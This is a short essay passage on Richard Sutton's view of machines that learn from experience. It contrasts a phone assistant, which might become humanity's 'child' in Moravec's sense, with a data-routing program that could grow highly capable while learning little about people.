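Not every such machine would grow up among people, either. When a Sequoia interviewer asked Sutton what a machine that learns from experience might look like, he suggested a robot, an assistant on a phone, or a program that learns to route data packets through the internet. The assistant might become our child in something like Moravec's sense, but the routing program could become extremely capable while learning hardly anything about the people whose messages it carried.
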